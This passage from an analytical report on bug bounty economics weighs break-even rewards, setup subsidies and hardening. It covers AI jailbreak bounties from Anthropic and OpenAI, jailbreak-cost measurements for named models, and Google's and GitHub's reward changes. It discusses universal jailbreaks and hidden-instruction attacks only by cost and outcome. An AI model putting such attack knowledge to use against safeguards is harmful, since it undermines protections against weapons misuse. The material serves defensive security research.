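Recurring costs don't shrink in this way. If each search uses $300 of model time, the break-even reward is $6,000 for both the first search and the twentieth. A one-off cost can also become recurring if the asset changes so often that researchers have to keep rebuilding their environment. HackerOne advises freezing non-critical updates during a bounty so that the asset doesn't change while researchers are testing it. A freeze would also prevent much of this rebuilding.

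A bounty table pays everyone the same amount per finding, however many searches they make. A researcher who searches 20 times can expect five findings. Paying them $9,600 per finding instead of $4,800 would give them an extra $24,000 to cover a setup that cost them $1,200. At $6,000 per finding, a researcher who searches only once loses $900 on average.

Even a $9,600 reward may not attract newcomers. They have a 75% chance of earning nothing from their first search, and they don't yet know whether they will want to make a second. If inexperience lowers their chance of success to 10%, their break-even reward is $24,000. Anyone who doesn't have $1,200 to spend can't take part, however large the reward.

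### What a higher reward covers

The increases that platforms recommend may be too small to cover a substantial setup. In April 2019, McCracken advised moving an asset up one of Bugcrowd's ranges if access is restricted. Based on the midpoints in Bugcrowd's older pricing model and the chances assumed earlier for GitHub's tables, moving from the lowest range to the next adds roughly $52 to the expected earnings from a search, which is less than an hour's pay in the base case. A researcher would need about 23 searches to recover the cost of a $1,200 setup.

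Moving from HackerOne's base table to its higher one adds $325 per search on the same assumptions, so the researcher would recover the money in about four searches. That is reasonable for someone who plans to stay with the programme, but not for someone who wants to try it once.

### Supplying the setup instead

Suppose 20 researchers are interested in an asset with a $1,200 setup cost. Ten would search once and ten would search four times, and each search has a 25% chance of success.

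| Offer | Who takes part | Expected findings | Expected cost | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,600 reward | All 20 | 12.5 | $120,000 | $9,600 |
| $6,000 reward | The ten who search four times | 10 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| $4,800 reward, with setup supplied for $1,200 each | All 20 | 12.5 | $84,000 | $6,720 |
| $4,800 reward, with setup supplied for $300 each | All 20 | 12.5 | $66,000 | $5,280 |

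Supplying the setup costs much less than raising the reward enough to attract everyone, but it isn't always the best choice. If the organisation pays the full $1,200 per person, it gets 2.5 more findings than it would by offering a $6,000 reward, but spends $24,000 more, or $9,600 per extra finding. An organisation that is happy to rely on repeat researchers could reasonably choose the $6,000 reward.

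The last row is realistic when the organisation can provide access for less than researchers would pay. A company that runs its own model can supply usage at cost, build one agent environment and copy it for every researcher. A company that rents its model from a supplier saves less on usage but can still share the environment.

HackerOne's AI guide recommends a sandbox, a separate copy of the system that contains dummy data and that the organisation can reset. It also suggests ready-made accounts or API keys, rate limits that testers can ask to have raised, a diagram of how data moves through the system, sample requests, and a 5–10 minute introductory recording. Documentation can be especially good value. If an engineer spends 20 hours writing documentation that saves 20 researchers ten hours each, it removes $12,000 of setup cost, with researchers' time valued at $60 an hour.

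In its 2026 maturity framework, HackerOne treats clear instructions for any special access steps as a basic practice. It places free or reimbursed paid accounts, API keys and sandboxes in the "Competitive" tier, for programmes that stand out to researchers. HackerOne says lowering the learning curve attracts more researchers and better findings, but gives no data on the size of the effect.

Bugcrowd recommends giving each researcher two accounts, even if that means admitting fewer people, because a researcher with one account can't safely test whether it can reach another customer's data. It also warns against shared logins, since anyone who changes the password locks out everyone else. For applications that only accept visitors from one country, Bugcrowd's *Providing Access to Your Program* suggests setting up a small proxy server for researchers abroad. That could be cheaper than moving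 the whole asset up a range, as McCracken's rule would require if researchers had to live in that country.

HackerOne recommends simplifying access and paying more for a complex setup, but doesn't say whether an organisation that simplifies access still needs to pay more. It usually doesn't, according to the break-even formula, unless the asset is also well tested. The 37 findings imagined earlier for a programme's first month would cost $75,000 under the higher bounty table instead of $31,500, so removing the setup work would be the cheaper option if it cost less than $43,500.

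Free access may also bring in more rivals. If that lowers each researcher's chance of success from 25% to 20%, the break-even reward rises from $4,800 to $6,000, which cancels part of the saving.

### Participation fees

A participation fee pays researchers for searching, whether or not they find anything. Google (2015) introduced grants of up to $3,133.70 for research on its ordinary products and services. It paid the grants before the work began, with "no strings attached", and researchers could still earn the usual rewards for any flaws they found.

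In the base case with a $1,200 setup, a $1,200 fee brings the break-even reward back down to $4,800. Google's maximum grant would exceed the full $2,400 cost of one search, so the researcher would profit even without a finding. A fee can also cover things that an organisation can't easily supply, such as time spent learning a specialised subject. But someone can take the money and do very little. To reduce this risk, a programme could pay half at the start and half when the researcher submits a log of what they tried. Logs of failed searches would also help the programme estimate p.

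### What AI programmes supply

Anthropic has repeatedly combined free access with large rewards. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered early access to an unreleased safety system and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 and early access to new classifiers, which are filters meant to stop Claude from helping with weapons. The 2026 programme pays up to $35,000 and gives accepted participants free use of a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest public one. Anthropic doesn't put a dollar value on the free access.

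Early access differs from credits because researchers can't buy an unreleased system, however high the reward. But access alone doesn't pay for their time. In December 2024, OpenAI let safety researchers apply to test frontier models early but announced no payments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In the base case, a researcher would still give away $1,200 of work per search.

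OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) relies more on the reward, offering $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is $15,000 above Anthropic's maximum. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI announced no credits for them. If Anthropic's free access saves a researcher $1,200, that access is worth more than the extra $15,000 to anyone whose chance of success is below 8%. This assumes that the two challenges are equally hard and that Anthropic pays its maximum, although it uses a sliding scale. The comparison therefore shows only that free access can matter more than a large difference in rewards when success is unlikely, not which offer is better.

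Both companies save returning researchers some of the effort of vetting. Anthropic carried its 2024 participants into the 2025 programme, and OpenAI doesn't require people who applied to the GPT-5.5 programme to apply again.

OpenAI has also offered small grants of API credits, but SecurityWeek describes these as help for researchers prototyping security tools, not for bounty searches, and gives no amount. Other programmes leave researchers to arrange their own access. Microsoft won't provide consoles or paid accounts for its Xbox bounty, which pays $400 to $20,000, but it says researchers need neither. In April 2024, Bugcrowd's own programme limited researchers to accounts they could create themselves. This is a minor obstacle when accounts are free, but it may prevent newcomers from testing paid features.

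### Objections to subsidies

People may take free credits and use them for their own projects. Anthropic restricts its free model to authorised testing and requires participants to open their developer accounts with a HackerOne email address, which makes misuse easier to trace. A programme can also cap each person's credits and release them in stages. It can afford some waste. In the example with 20 researchers, supplying the setup at $1,200 each saves $36,000 compared with the $9,600 reward, enough to cover another 30 people who take the setup and never search.

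Strict vetting reduces abuse but adds to the setup cost for honest newcomers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes a trial environment without sensitive information, where applicants who lack a record could show how they search. A language model might grade their attempts. Unlike a demand for past experience, the trial is a requirement newcomers can meet, but it should be short because it would take up applicants' time.

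An organisation that subsidises setup also loses one of the main attractions of a bounty, paying only for valid findings. If an asset had no findable flaws, the $9,600 offer would cost nothing, while supplying 20 setups at $1,200 each would cost $24,000. Without the subsidy, though, researchers would bear the whole loss, and they may stay away next time. A large organisation can usually absorb that risk more easily than a person making a first search. A small organisation can start by providing documentation and a few accounts.

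The technical objection is that a sandbox may differ from the live system. It could contain flaws that customers never face, or lack the connections that make a real attack possible. Bugcrowd still prefers test environments where possible, because they usually hold no customer data, can't disrupt real users, and make it easier to issue accounts and fake payment cards. HackerOne's framework says that a test environment should supplement access to the live system, not replace it, and that programmes should document how the two differ.

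For the online shop's assistant, researchers could look for hidden-instruction attacks in a sandbox with invented orders. Staff could then repeat a successful attack on the live system, using two accounts the shop owns. They should restore the normal rate limits before setting the severity, because an attack that needs 10,000 prompts an hour may be impossible for a real customer. If the attack fails on the live system only because of a defence that the sandbox lacked and the shop never told researchers about, the shop should still pay something for the work.

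## Hardening and the effort needed to break a system

Defences that stop an attack on the live system, one form of hardening, mainly raise the hours a search takes (h in the break-even formula). In the base case, a search takes 20 hours and the break-even reward is $4,800. If hardening raises that to 100 hours and the chance of success stays at 25%, the search costs $6,000 and the break-even reward is $24,000. If hardening also halves the chance of success, the break-even reward is $48,000. HackerOne's highest recommended minimum is $10,000, and the company gives no figure for its tier for significantly hardened assets.

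An organisation that wants to fill that gap needs to know how much effort it takes to attack its own asset successfully. It can't work this out from a list of defences, because two filters that miss the same attacks are hardly better than one.

### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a forbidden result. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters for its Claude models cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost of one success by dividing the average effort per attempt by the success rate. If each attempt cost $2, the filters would raise the cost of one success from $2.33 to about $45, or about 20 times as much.

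Two systems with the same attack success rate can take very different amounts of effort to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that if attackers break two models every time within a fixed budget, both score 100%, even if one took ten times as much work. An average over many prompts also includes many poor attacks. In Anthropic's test, a 4.4% success rate meant that 440 of 10,000 prompts still worked, and an attacker needs only one of them. Bounty researchers spend most of their time finding such a prompt, so the hours spent searching are a better guide than the success rate to what a programme has to pay.

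### Expert hours and search costs

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the expert time needed to break two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on many forbidden requests) for biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and needed a new attack.

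At $60 an hour, the labour cost of breaking the system rises from $10 to about $420. The second system is much harder to break than the first, but a skilled person could still do it in a working day, so a programme should look at the hours rather than the multiple. The comparison also rests on one success per system, so luck may account for some of the difference. The institute thinks a novice would take far longer. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

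Hardening is also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the time needed to break one model as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A programme that called this model "hardened" and paid the higher rate for every safety finding would overpay for nearly all of them. It should pay the higher rate only for biological misuse findings. The newest model is not necessarily the hardest to break either. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

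FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the cost of a search in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, a looser standard than OpenAI's, which requires an answer to every question.

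| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The nonprofit's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the figures reflect search difficulty, not market prices. The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. Even if 3 in 1,000 random attacks worked, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 tries.

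The bound also applies only to the attacks in the toolkit, which left out methods that adapt to a model's answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that Timm and colleagues couldn't break, to help with cyberattacks.

### Schechter's cost to break

A bounty can serve as a measure of hardening. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined the cost to break a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". He borrowed the idea from cryptographers, who estimate what an adversary would have to spend on the best available tools. He hoped a figure in dollars would let customers compare products and so give developers a commercial reason to improve security.

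The cost to break a system is close to the break-even reward of whoever can break it most cheaply. It can also be compared with the value of what the system protects. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That exception matters a great deal for AI systems, because anyone who learns a universal jailbreak can reuse it at almost no cost.

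Schechter proposed using rewards to set upper and lower limits on the cost of breaking a system. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack, that cost was at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price. To set a lower limit, the company offers $5,000 for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the system costs at least $5,000. The security company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys.

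The upper limit is more reliable than the lower one because somebody has produced an attack. The lower limit depends on the assumption that everyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward will try. An unclaimed reward shows only that nobody was both able and willing to claim it. People with the right skills may not have heard of the offer, may have failed the vetting, or may earn more elsewhere. eWeek's *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique* makes a related complaint, that a vendor gets nearly free labour and can advertise its product as unbeaten if nobody finds a flaw.

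The rule on duplicates further weakens the lower limit. Suppose a search costs $1,200 and finds a working attack half the time, so a criminal can expect to spend $2,400 per attack. A researcher who loses half of those findings to a faster rival is paid for only one search in four and needs a reward of $4,800 to break even. A $4,000 reward could then go unclaimed even though a criminal could break the system for much less.

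A fixed reward can also be far too high. If the developer of Grok 4.5 offered $35,000 for each universal jailbreak and accepted all 385 of the expert-guided ones as different, it would owe almost $13.5 million. Schechter's solution was to start with a low reward and raise it over time. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long, because the next-cheapest person will claim the reward as soon as it covers their costs. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) uses the price that this competition produces as the measure of quality. Ozment later analysed the scheme as an auction and argued that it had both fixable and fundamental problems.

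For AI systems, any lower limit applies only to the version that researchers tested, since a model update can undo earlier repairs.

### Anthropic's tests

An unclaimed reward is more informative if the organisation also records how much effort people put in. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this in its first test. The company invited 405 people through HackerOne and offered them up to $15,000 to get a filtered version of Claude to answer ten questions about weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. Nobody got more than six of the ten answers in about as much detail as an unfiltered model would give.

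The 3,000-hour figure is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, which they calibrated against what participants reported. Their average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per hour of searching, 3,000 hours without one imply with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 1,000 hours on average. At $60 an hour, 1,000 hours of work costs $60,000, four times the reward. But this calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak. The 183 participants spent only about 16 hours each on average, so they could have missed an attack that takes one expert 100 hours of continuous work.

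The tested system was also a prototype that refused too many harmless questions. An assistant that refuses everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless to customers, so a programme should publish the refusal rate next to any claim about hardening. Anthropic's improved filters raised the refusal rate on its ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic opened a version with improved filters to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, then announced two prizes on 5 February: $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers, and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four entrants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It paid $55,000 in total, $25,000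 more than it had promised, because it also chose to reward the two entrants who hadn't qualified for a prize. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total and number of winners.

Anthropic counts 339 participants and roughly 3,700 hours. Its results chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the count excludes anyone who failed it. The winning pair worked far fewer hours than the total. Even if both had worked 16 hours a day all week, they would have spent 224 hours, or $13,440 of time. Schechter's measure concerns the cheapest attacker, so the total hours in a contest overstate the cost to break. The winners' hours understate it because they exclude capable people who tried just as hard and failed.

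The first two tests can't show whether a larger prize produces more jailbreaks, because the second also used a different version of the filters and was open to anyone. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer counted, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic didn't fix anything while the challenge was running.

Anthropic closed its next programme, which offered rewards of up to $25,000, on 18 May 2025 without saying whether anyone had succeeded, and moved the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. For its next generation of filters, Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These filters may well be stronger than the first prototype, but there is less evidence from human testing. By the same calculation as before, 1,700 hours without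 a universal jailbreak imply an average of more than about 570 hours to find one, compared with 1,000 for the prototype.

The current terms, dated March 2026, offer up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic now pays for every new technique, not just the first, so a second researcher with a different method can still earn the full amount. The top reward has more than doubled since the first test. Under the break-even formula, stronger filters would justify a higher reward, but Anthropic also says the potential consequences of a jailbreak grow with its models' abilities, so the increase could reflect harm as much as effort.

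### What a prize pays per hour

Nobody earned the full $15,000 in the first test. If one person had, the award would have come to at most $5 per hour of the participants' combined time.

| Test | Amount | Estimated hours | Amount per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, one full award | $15,000 | 3,000 | $5.00 |
| First test, one full award, average estimate of hours | $15,000 | 4,720 | $3.18 |
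| February 2025, promised prizes | $30,000 | 3,700 | $8.11 |
| February 2025, actual payments | $55,000 | 3,700 | $14.86 |

At $60 an hour, 3,000 hours of work would cost $180,000. A prize can therefore buy a lot of testing cheaply, and the organisation pays little or nothing if its defences hold.

It is less clear why researchers accept these terms. The average participant's sixteen hours were worth about $980, so a $15,000 award makes up for that time only if the chance of winning is at least 6.6%. If all 183 participants had had that chance, they would have found about 12 universal jailbreaks. They found none, so they must have overestimated their chances, valued their time at much less than $60 an hour, or taken part for other reasons, such as curiosity or early access to the system. The February challenge offered no prize in its first two days, and people still joined.

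This goodwill may not last, because researchers who learn that a few thousand hours produced one winner, or none, have good reason to spend their time elsewhere. Those with well-paid alternatives will probably leave first. All-or-nothing prizes also discourage long searches, since someone who spends 80 hours and answers seven of eight questions is paid nothing. An organisation that relies on a prize should expect many short attempts and few of the long ones needed to break a hardened system.

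Paying for partial success reduces this problem. The first test was less harsh than the $5 figure suggests, because Sharma and colleagues tied pay to the share of questions answered. The current programme uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The organisation can also use partial awards to track how close people are getting. However, a technique that gets answers to only three questions out of ten may be of little use to an attacker, so the first few answers should earn much less than the last few.

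### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's offers are closer to all-or-nothing, since partial awards are at its discretion. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for a $25,000 prize. In April 2026, OpenAI offered the same amount for GPT-5.5 but set only five questions, and in July it doubled the reward.

Reducing the number of questions can raise a bounty's value to a researcher as much as increasing the prize. A $25,000 prize is worth about $8,700 on average with ten questions and $14,800 with five, based on the 35% and 59% chances of success calculated earlier. Doubling the five-question prize to $50,000 raises its average value to about $29,500. Researchers aren't necessarily better off, though, because the questions or the filters may have become harder in the meantime.

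None of the announcements reports how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. When OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000, it gave no reason beyond strengthening its safeguards. It may have done so because nobody had claimed the $25,000, or because it wanted more people to apply. Without knowing how long participants spent, we can infer little from either amount about how hard OpenAI's models are to break.

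At $60 an hour, OpenAI's $50,000 reward pays for about 830 hours of searching per universal jailbreak found, counting the time of everyone who searches. Anthropic's $35,000 reward pays for about 580 hours. If OpenAI's filters were as hard to break as Anthropic's first prototype appeared to be, even the $50,000 reward would not cover the cost of the search.

### Exploit-broker prices

Prices for attacks on phones and browsers are the best-known example of payments rising with hardening. Exploit brokers buy zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't know about, and sell them to customers such as governments. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites press reports of what one broker, Crowdfense, offered in 2024.

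| Target | Reported offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Android | up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3–5 million |
| Safari | up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | up to $3 million |

According to the same reporting, prices multiplied as large vendors hardened their products. People in the industry attribute the increase to the greater complexity of attacks and the time needed to develop them, which is the argument for paying higher bounties for findings in hardened assets.

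The amounts brokers advertise don't carry over to bounties, though. They are offers, not recorded payments, and Pesoli and colleagues stress that brokers pay for "exclusive, working capability". The buyer wants an attack that runs reliably on current devices, avoids detection and stays secret so that nobody repairs the flaw. A bounty programme pays for a report it can use to repair the flaw, after which the attack is worthless. Sellers to brokers therefore do more work and hand over something that keeps its value for longer. They may also take on legal risk.

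The price also depends on what else the buyer could use. Someone who wants to read messages on a particular iPhone has to break into that phone, but someone who wants forbidden help from an AI model can try another model, which FAR.AI's results suggest may cost $58 to break. As long as a weak model is capable enough for the buyer's purpose, the market price of a jailbreak for a well-defended one is limited, however long it took to find. AI developers therefore don't need to match the millions that brokers offer for phone exploits, though they can still learn from the direction in which those prices have moved.

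### Harm avoided and effort

The main objection to a premium for hardening is that an organisation should pay for the harm it avoids, not for researchers' effort. A flaw that exposes every customer's orders is equally damaging whether it took ten minutes or 100 hours to find. Paying for effort could also reward slow researchers over quick ones.

A bounty programme sets its payments before anyone starts searching, so someone who breaks a hardened assistant in ten minutes earns the same as someone who needs 100 hours. Expected effort matters only because it helps the programme estimate how much it must offer to attract people.

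A programme should pay no more for a report than the expected loss that a fix avoids. Hardening can lower that loss while raising the reward researchers need to break even. Suppose an attack on the online shop's refund tool would cost the shop $400,000, and a criminal has a 20% chance of finding it before the shop can fix it. A report is then worth $80,000 to the shop, far more than the base-case reward of $4,800. If hardening cuts the criminal's chance to 5%, the report is worth $20,000, but researchers now need $24,000, so the shop should not offer that reward.

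Harm and effort both justify a high payment when the possible loss is large enough to offset the lower chance of an attack. If that chance is 5%, the shop can justify paying $24,000 if the loss would be at least $480,000. Hardened assets will often meet this condition, because organisations usually put their strongest defences around whatever would hurt them most. Jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon are the clearest case, because preventing even a very small chance of such a catastrophe is worth a great deal.

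Hardening doesn't always justify a higher reward. If an image generator's filter against pictures of blood takes 100 hours to beat, a researcher needs $24,000 to try, but the picture does almost no harm.

The reverse case is a flaw that is easy to find and very damaging. AI Frontiers reports that an alleged narrow jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic's bounty pays for universal jailbreaks related to biology, so such a finding would have earned nothing under its published terms, although an early private report could have been worth far more to the company than $35,000. A programme can correct this by giving such findings a high severity level, even when the affected part of the system is not hardened.

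## What happens when rewards are raised or cut

Prior testing, setup cost and hardening can justify a higher payment only if researchers respond to money. The best evidence that they do comes from Google, which sharply raised the rewards in its main bounty programme in July 2024. Two years later, GitHub and Google's Chrome team cut many of their rewards, although outsiders had been testing both companies' products for more than a decade.

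### Google's increase in July 2024

Google's largest reward, for running code on its servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while payments for its least important sites barely changed. Wang and colleagues, all of whom had ties to Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers, leaving out duplicates and anything found through grants or live events. (The monthly averages in the paper multiply out to 927, so one of its numbers may be a misprint.)

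For comparison, the study used two Google programmes whose reward tables had hardly changed since 2022, one for product abuse and one for open-source software. The two programmes received 367 findings from 199 researchers, very few of whom moved between programmes. If better tools or a general rise in interest had caused the growth in the main programme, these two should have grown as well.

| | Before | After | Change |
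|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme, findings a month | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Main programme, average reward | $1,507 | $4,175 | +177% |
| Comparison programmes, findings a month | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% |
| Comparison programmes, average reward | $1,783 | $3,142 | +76% |

The main programme received about 13 more findings a month. If it had grown by only 11%, like the comparison programmes, it would have received about 39 a month. That leaves about nine extra findings a month to attribute to the higher rewards.

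Even that is uncertain. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but it would also include growth that was already under way. Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one line to the months before the increase and another to the months after it, and measures the gap between them in July 2024. The gap was again about 13 findings a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the true effect could be zero. A search that starts in July may not produce a finding for months, so they also looked for a change in slope, but that wasn't significant either. They conclude there is no definitive evidence that higher rewards raised the total.

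A second event complicates the result. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the announcement may have attracted researchers by itself. Cloud products had accounted for roughly 40% of findings, and when they were all excluded, the total no longer rose. Google also offered a large grant to some of its best researchers that December, which may have drawn them away from ordinary searching. The most valuable findings still increased when cloud products were excluded, so that result is more robust than the increase in the total.

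### Elasticity by value of finding

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. For Google, this was 37% divided by 177%, or about 0.21, so a 10% higher reward went with about 2% more findings. An elasticity above 1 means that quantity grows by a larger percentage than price.

Wang and colleagues also calculated it for three overlapping groups of valuable findings. "Top tier" refers to the importance of the affected site, "severity" refers to what the attack can do, and "exceptional" is a mark that Google's reviewers give to outstanding reports.

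| Findings | Extra findings a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Exceptional reports | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Top tier | about 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity of 7.24 is estimated from very few cases, about six top-tier findings in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Google also reworded its description of the top tier when it raised the rewards, so some of the growth could come from relabelling. The increase in exceptional reports doesn't depend on that wording, but its interval includes values below 1.

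Surprisingly, the share of findings rated high or critical rose only from about 28% to 33%, which could be chance. Higher rewards seem to have moved researchers towards more important targets and better reports, but not clearly towards more severe flaws. An organisation that raises payments for critical findings on all assets may not see the response that Google saw in its top tier.

These elasticities may be too low because they use the average reward Google paid, which depends on what researchers found as well as on the reward table. The average in the comparison programmes rose by 76% with no real change in what they offered. If better findings also account for part of the 177% rise in the main programme, the offer itself rose by less, and the elasticity is higher than 0.21.

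For a buyer, the cost of each extra finding is easier to use than an elasticity. Multiplying findings by average rewards gives monthly spending of about $53,000 before the increase and $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused all the growth, Google paid about $11,500 for each extra finding, nearly three times the new average reward, because it also paid more for findings it would have received anyway. On the same assumption, each extra top-tier finding cost about $17,600, only 6% more than the average top-tier reward, because few top-tier findings would have arrived at the old rewards.

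Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 from HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020, which is close to Google's overall figure. The agreement is reassuring because the settings were so different, with the typical payment in their data about a quarter of Google's average before the increase. They suspected that missing severity data hid a stronger response. Google's data only partly support this, since the elasticity for severe findings is barely higher than for all findings.

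Neither paper gives an elasticity for AI findings. AI products appear only in the 2025 figures that Wang and colleagues add at the end. Google opened new AI products to testing in its abuse programme that year, and most of the programme's additional exceptional reports concerned them. New targets can evidently attract good researchers, but these figures don't show how those researchers would respond to higher rewards.

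### Veterans and newcomers

Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws in total after the reward increase than before it. The drop was about as large as in other six-month periods, since some people always leave. But the same group found more top-tier flaws and wrote more exceptional reports, so those who stayed seem to have switched to bounty work that paid more.

Newcomers accounted for an unusually large share of the findings after the increase. The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, and most new researchers never find anything. The difference came from a few very productive people. An organisation that judged a pay rise by sign-ups could easily conclude that the rise had failed.

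Those people probably had other places to work. Wang and colleagues suggest that Google drew them away from competing programmes, although the researchers couldn't track anyone outside Google. If so, an organisation gains most by raising rewards when others don't, and would gain less if every AI programme adopted HackerOne's higher reward table at once.

The effect may also fade. Top-tier and exceptional findings tapered off later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found many of the easier ones. By then, other companies had raised their rewards and more researchers were using AI tools, so the cause is hard to establish.

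### GitHub's cut in July 2026

Until 2026, GitHub's *Rewards Structure* gave a payment range for each severity level. GitHub pays the general public less at every level for reports made from 27 July 2026.

| Severity level | Old range | Public table | Invited researchers | HackerOne's higher AI table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $20,000–30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ | $10,000 |
| High | $10,000–20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
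| Medium | $4,000–10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| Low | $617–2,000 | $250 | $1,000 | $500 |

GitHub now pays the public half the old minimum for critical, high and medium findings, and about 40% of the old minimum for low ones. It pays invited researchers the old maximum for critical and high findings, and an amount within the old range for medium and low ones. Invited researchers are paid much more than the public, mostly because GitHub cut the public rates.

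Under GitHub's old reward ranges, a search earned between $1,062 and $2,300 on average, using the chances assumed earlier for GitHub's tables. That covered the base-case cost of $1,200 except near the bottom of the ranges. A search now earns an average of $525 at public rates and at least $1,950 at invited rates.

GitHub says it made the change because its queue of reports keeps growing, as new researchers arrive and existing ones work faster. It doesn't claim that flaws in its products have become less harmful. It wants fewer poor reports and more time for researchers who consistently send good ones, and describes the new incentive as "You earn more by submitting better." It also limits public researchers to four initial reports if they haven't reached a threshold on HackerOne's measure of report quality.

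To join the invited group, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. On the same assumed chances, a researcher would need about 23 searches for an even chance of qualifying and would lose about $15,500 on them. Recovering that money at invited rates would take roughly another 21 searches. An expert whose chances are three times as good would earn $1,575 a search at public rates and make a profit from the start. The public programme is therefore a reasonable way for experts to join the invited group, but most other people would find it a poor source of income.

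GitHub's public table matches HackerOne's higher AI table, except that GitHub pays half as much for low-severity findings. This may be a coincidence, since all the amounts are round. But GitHub cut its public rewards to nearly the same amounts that HackerOne recommends for staying competitive on a well-tested AI system. A company that wants GitHub's best researchers to look at its AI assistant is competing with GitHub's table for invited researchers, which pays at least three times as much as the public table for a critical finding.

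Google's elasticities give a rough estimate of how many reports GitHub could lose. If researchers responded to a cut as they did to the increase, halving all payments would reduce total findings by about 13% (an elasticity of 0.21) and exceptional reports by about 78% (an elasticity of 2.16). Google's estimates may not apply to GitHub, and the second elasticity is very imprecise. Still, the difference explains why a company might lower its public rates and protect its best researchers from the change. GitHub's announcement came too early to show any effect of the new payment tables, so whether the plan works is unknown.

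### Google's changes to Chrome and Android

Google reversed course on Chrome's bug bounties in less than two years. In August 2024 it revised them to encourage deeper research, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, and the maximum after that year's changes was $250,000 (Google, 2025). In 2026 it lowered the base reward for memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses memory, to $500. Multipliers raise that amount if an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that some rewards are now a tenth of what they were. After a surge of AI-driven reports, Google also dropped the bonuses it had added in 2025 for certain serious flaws. A complete attack on Chrome can still earn $250,000.

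At the same time, Google raised its largest Android rewards by half.

| Attack on a Pixel phone | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the security chip with no action by the victim, and persists | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The same without persisting | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Extracts data from the phone's secure element | $250,000 | $375,000 |

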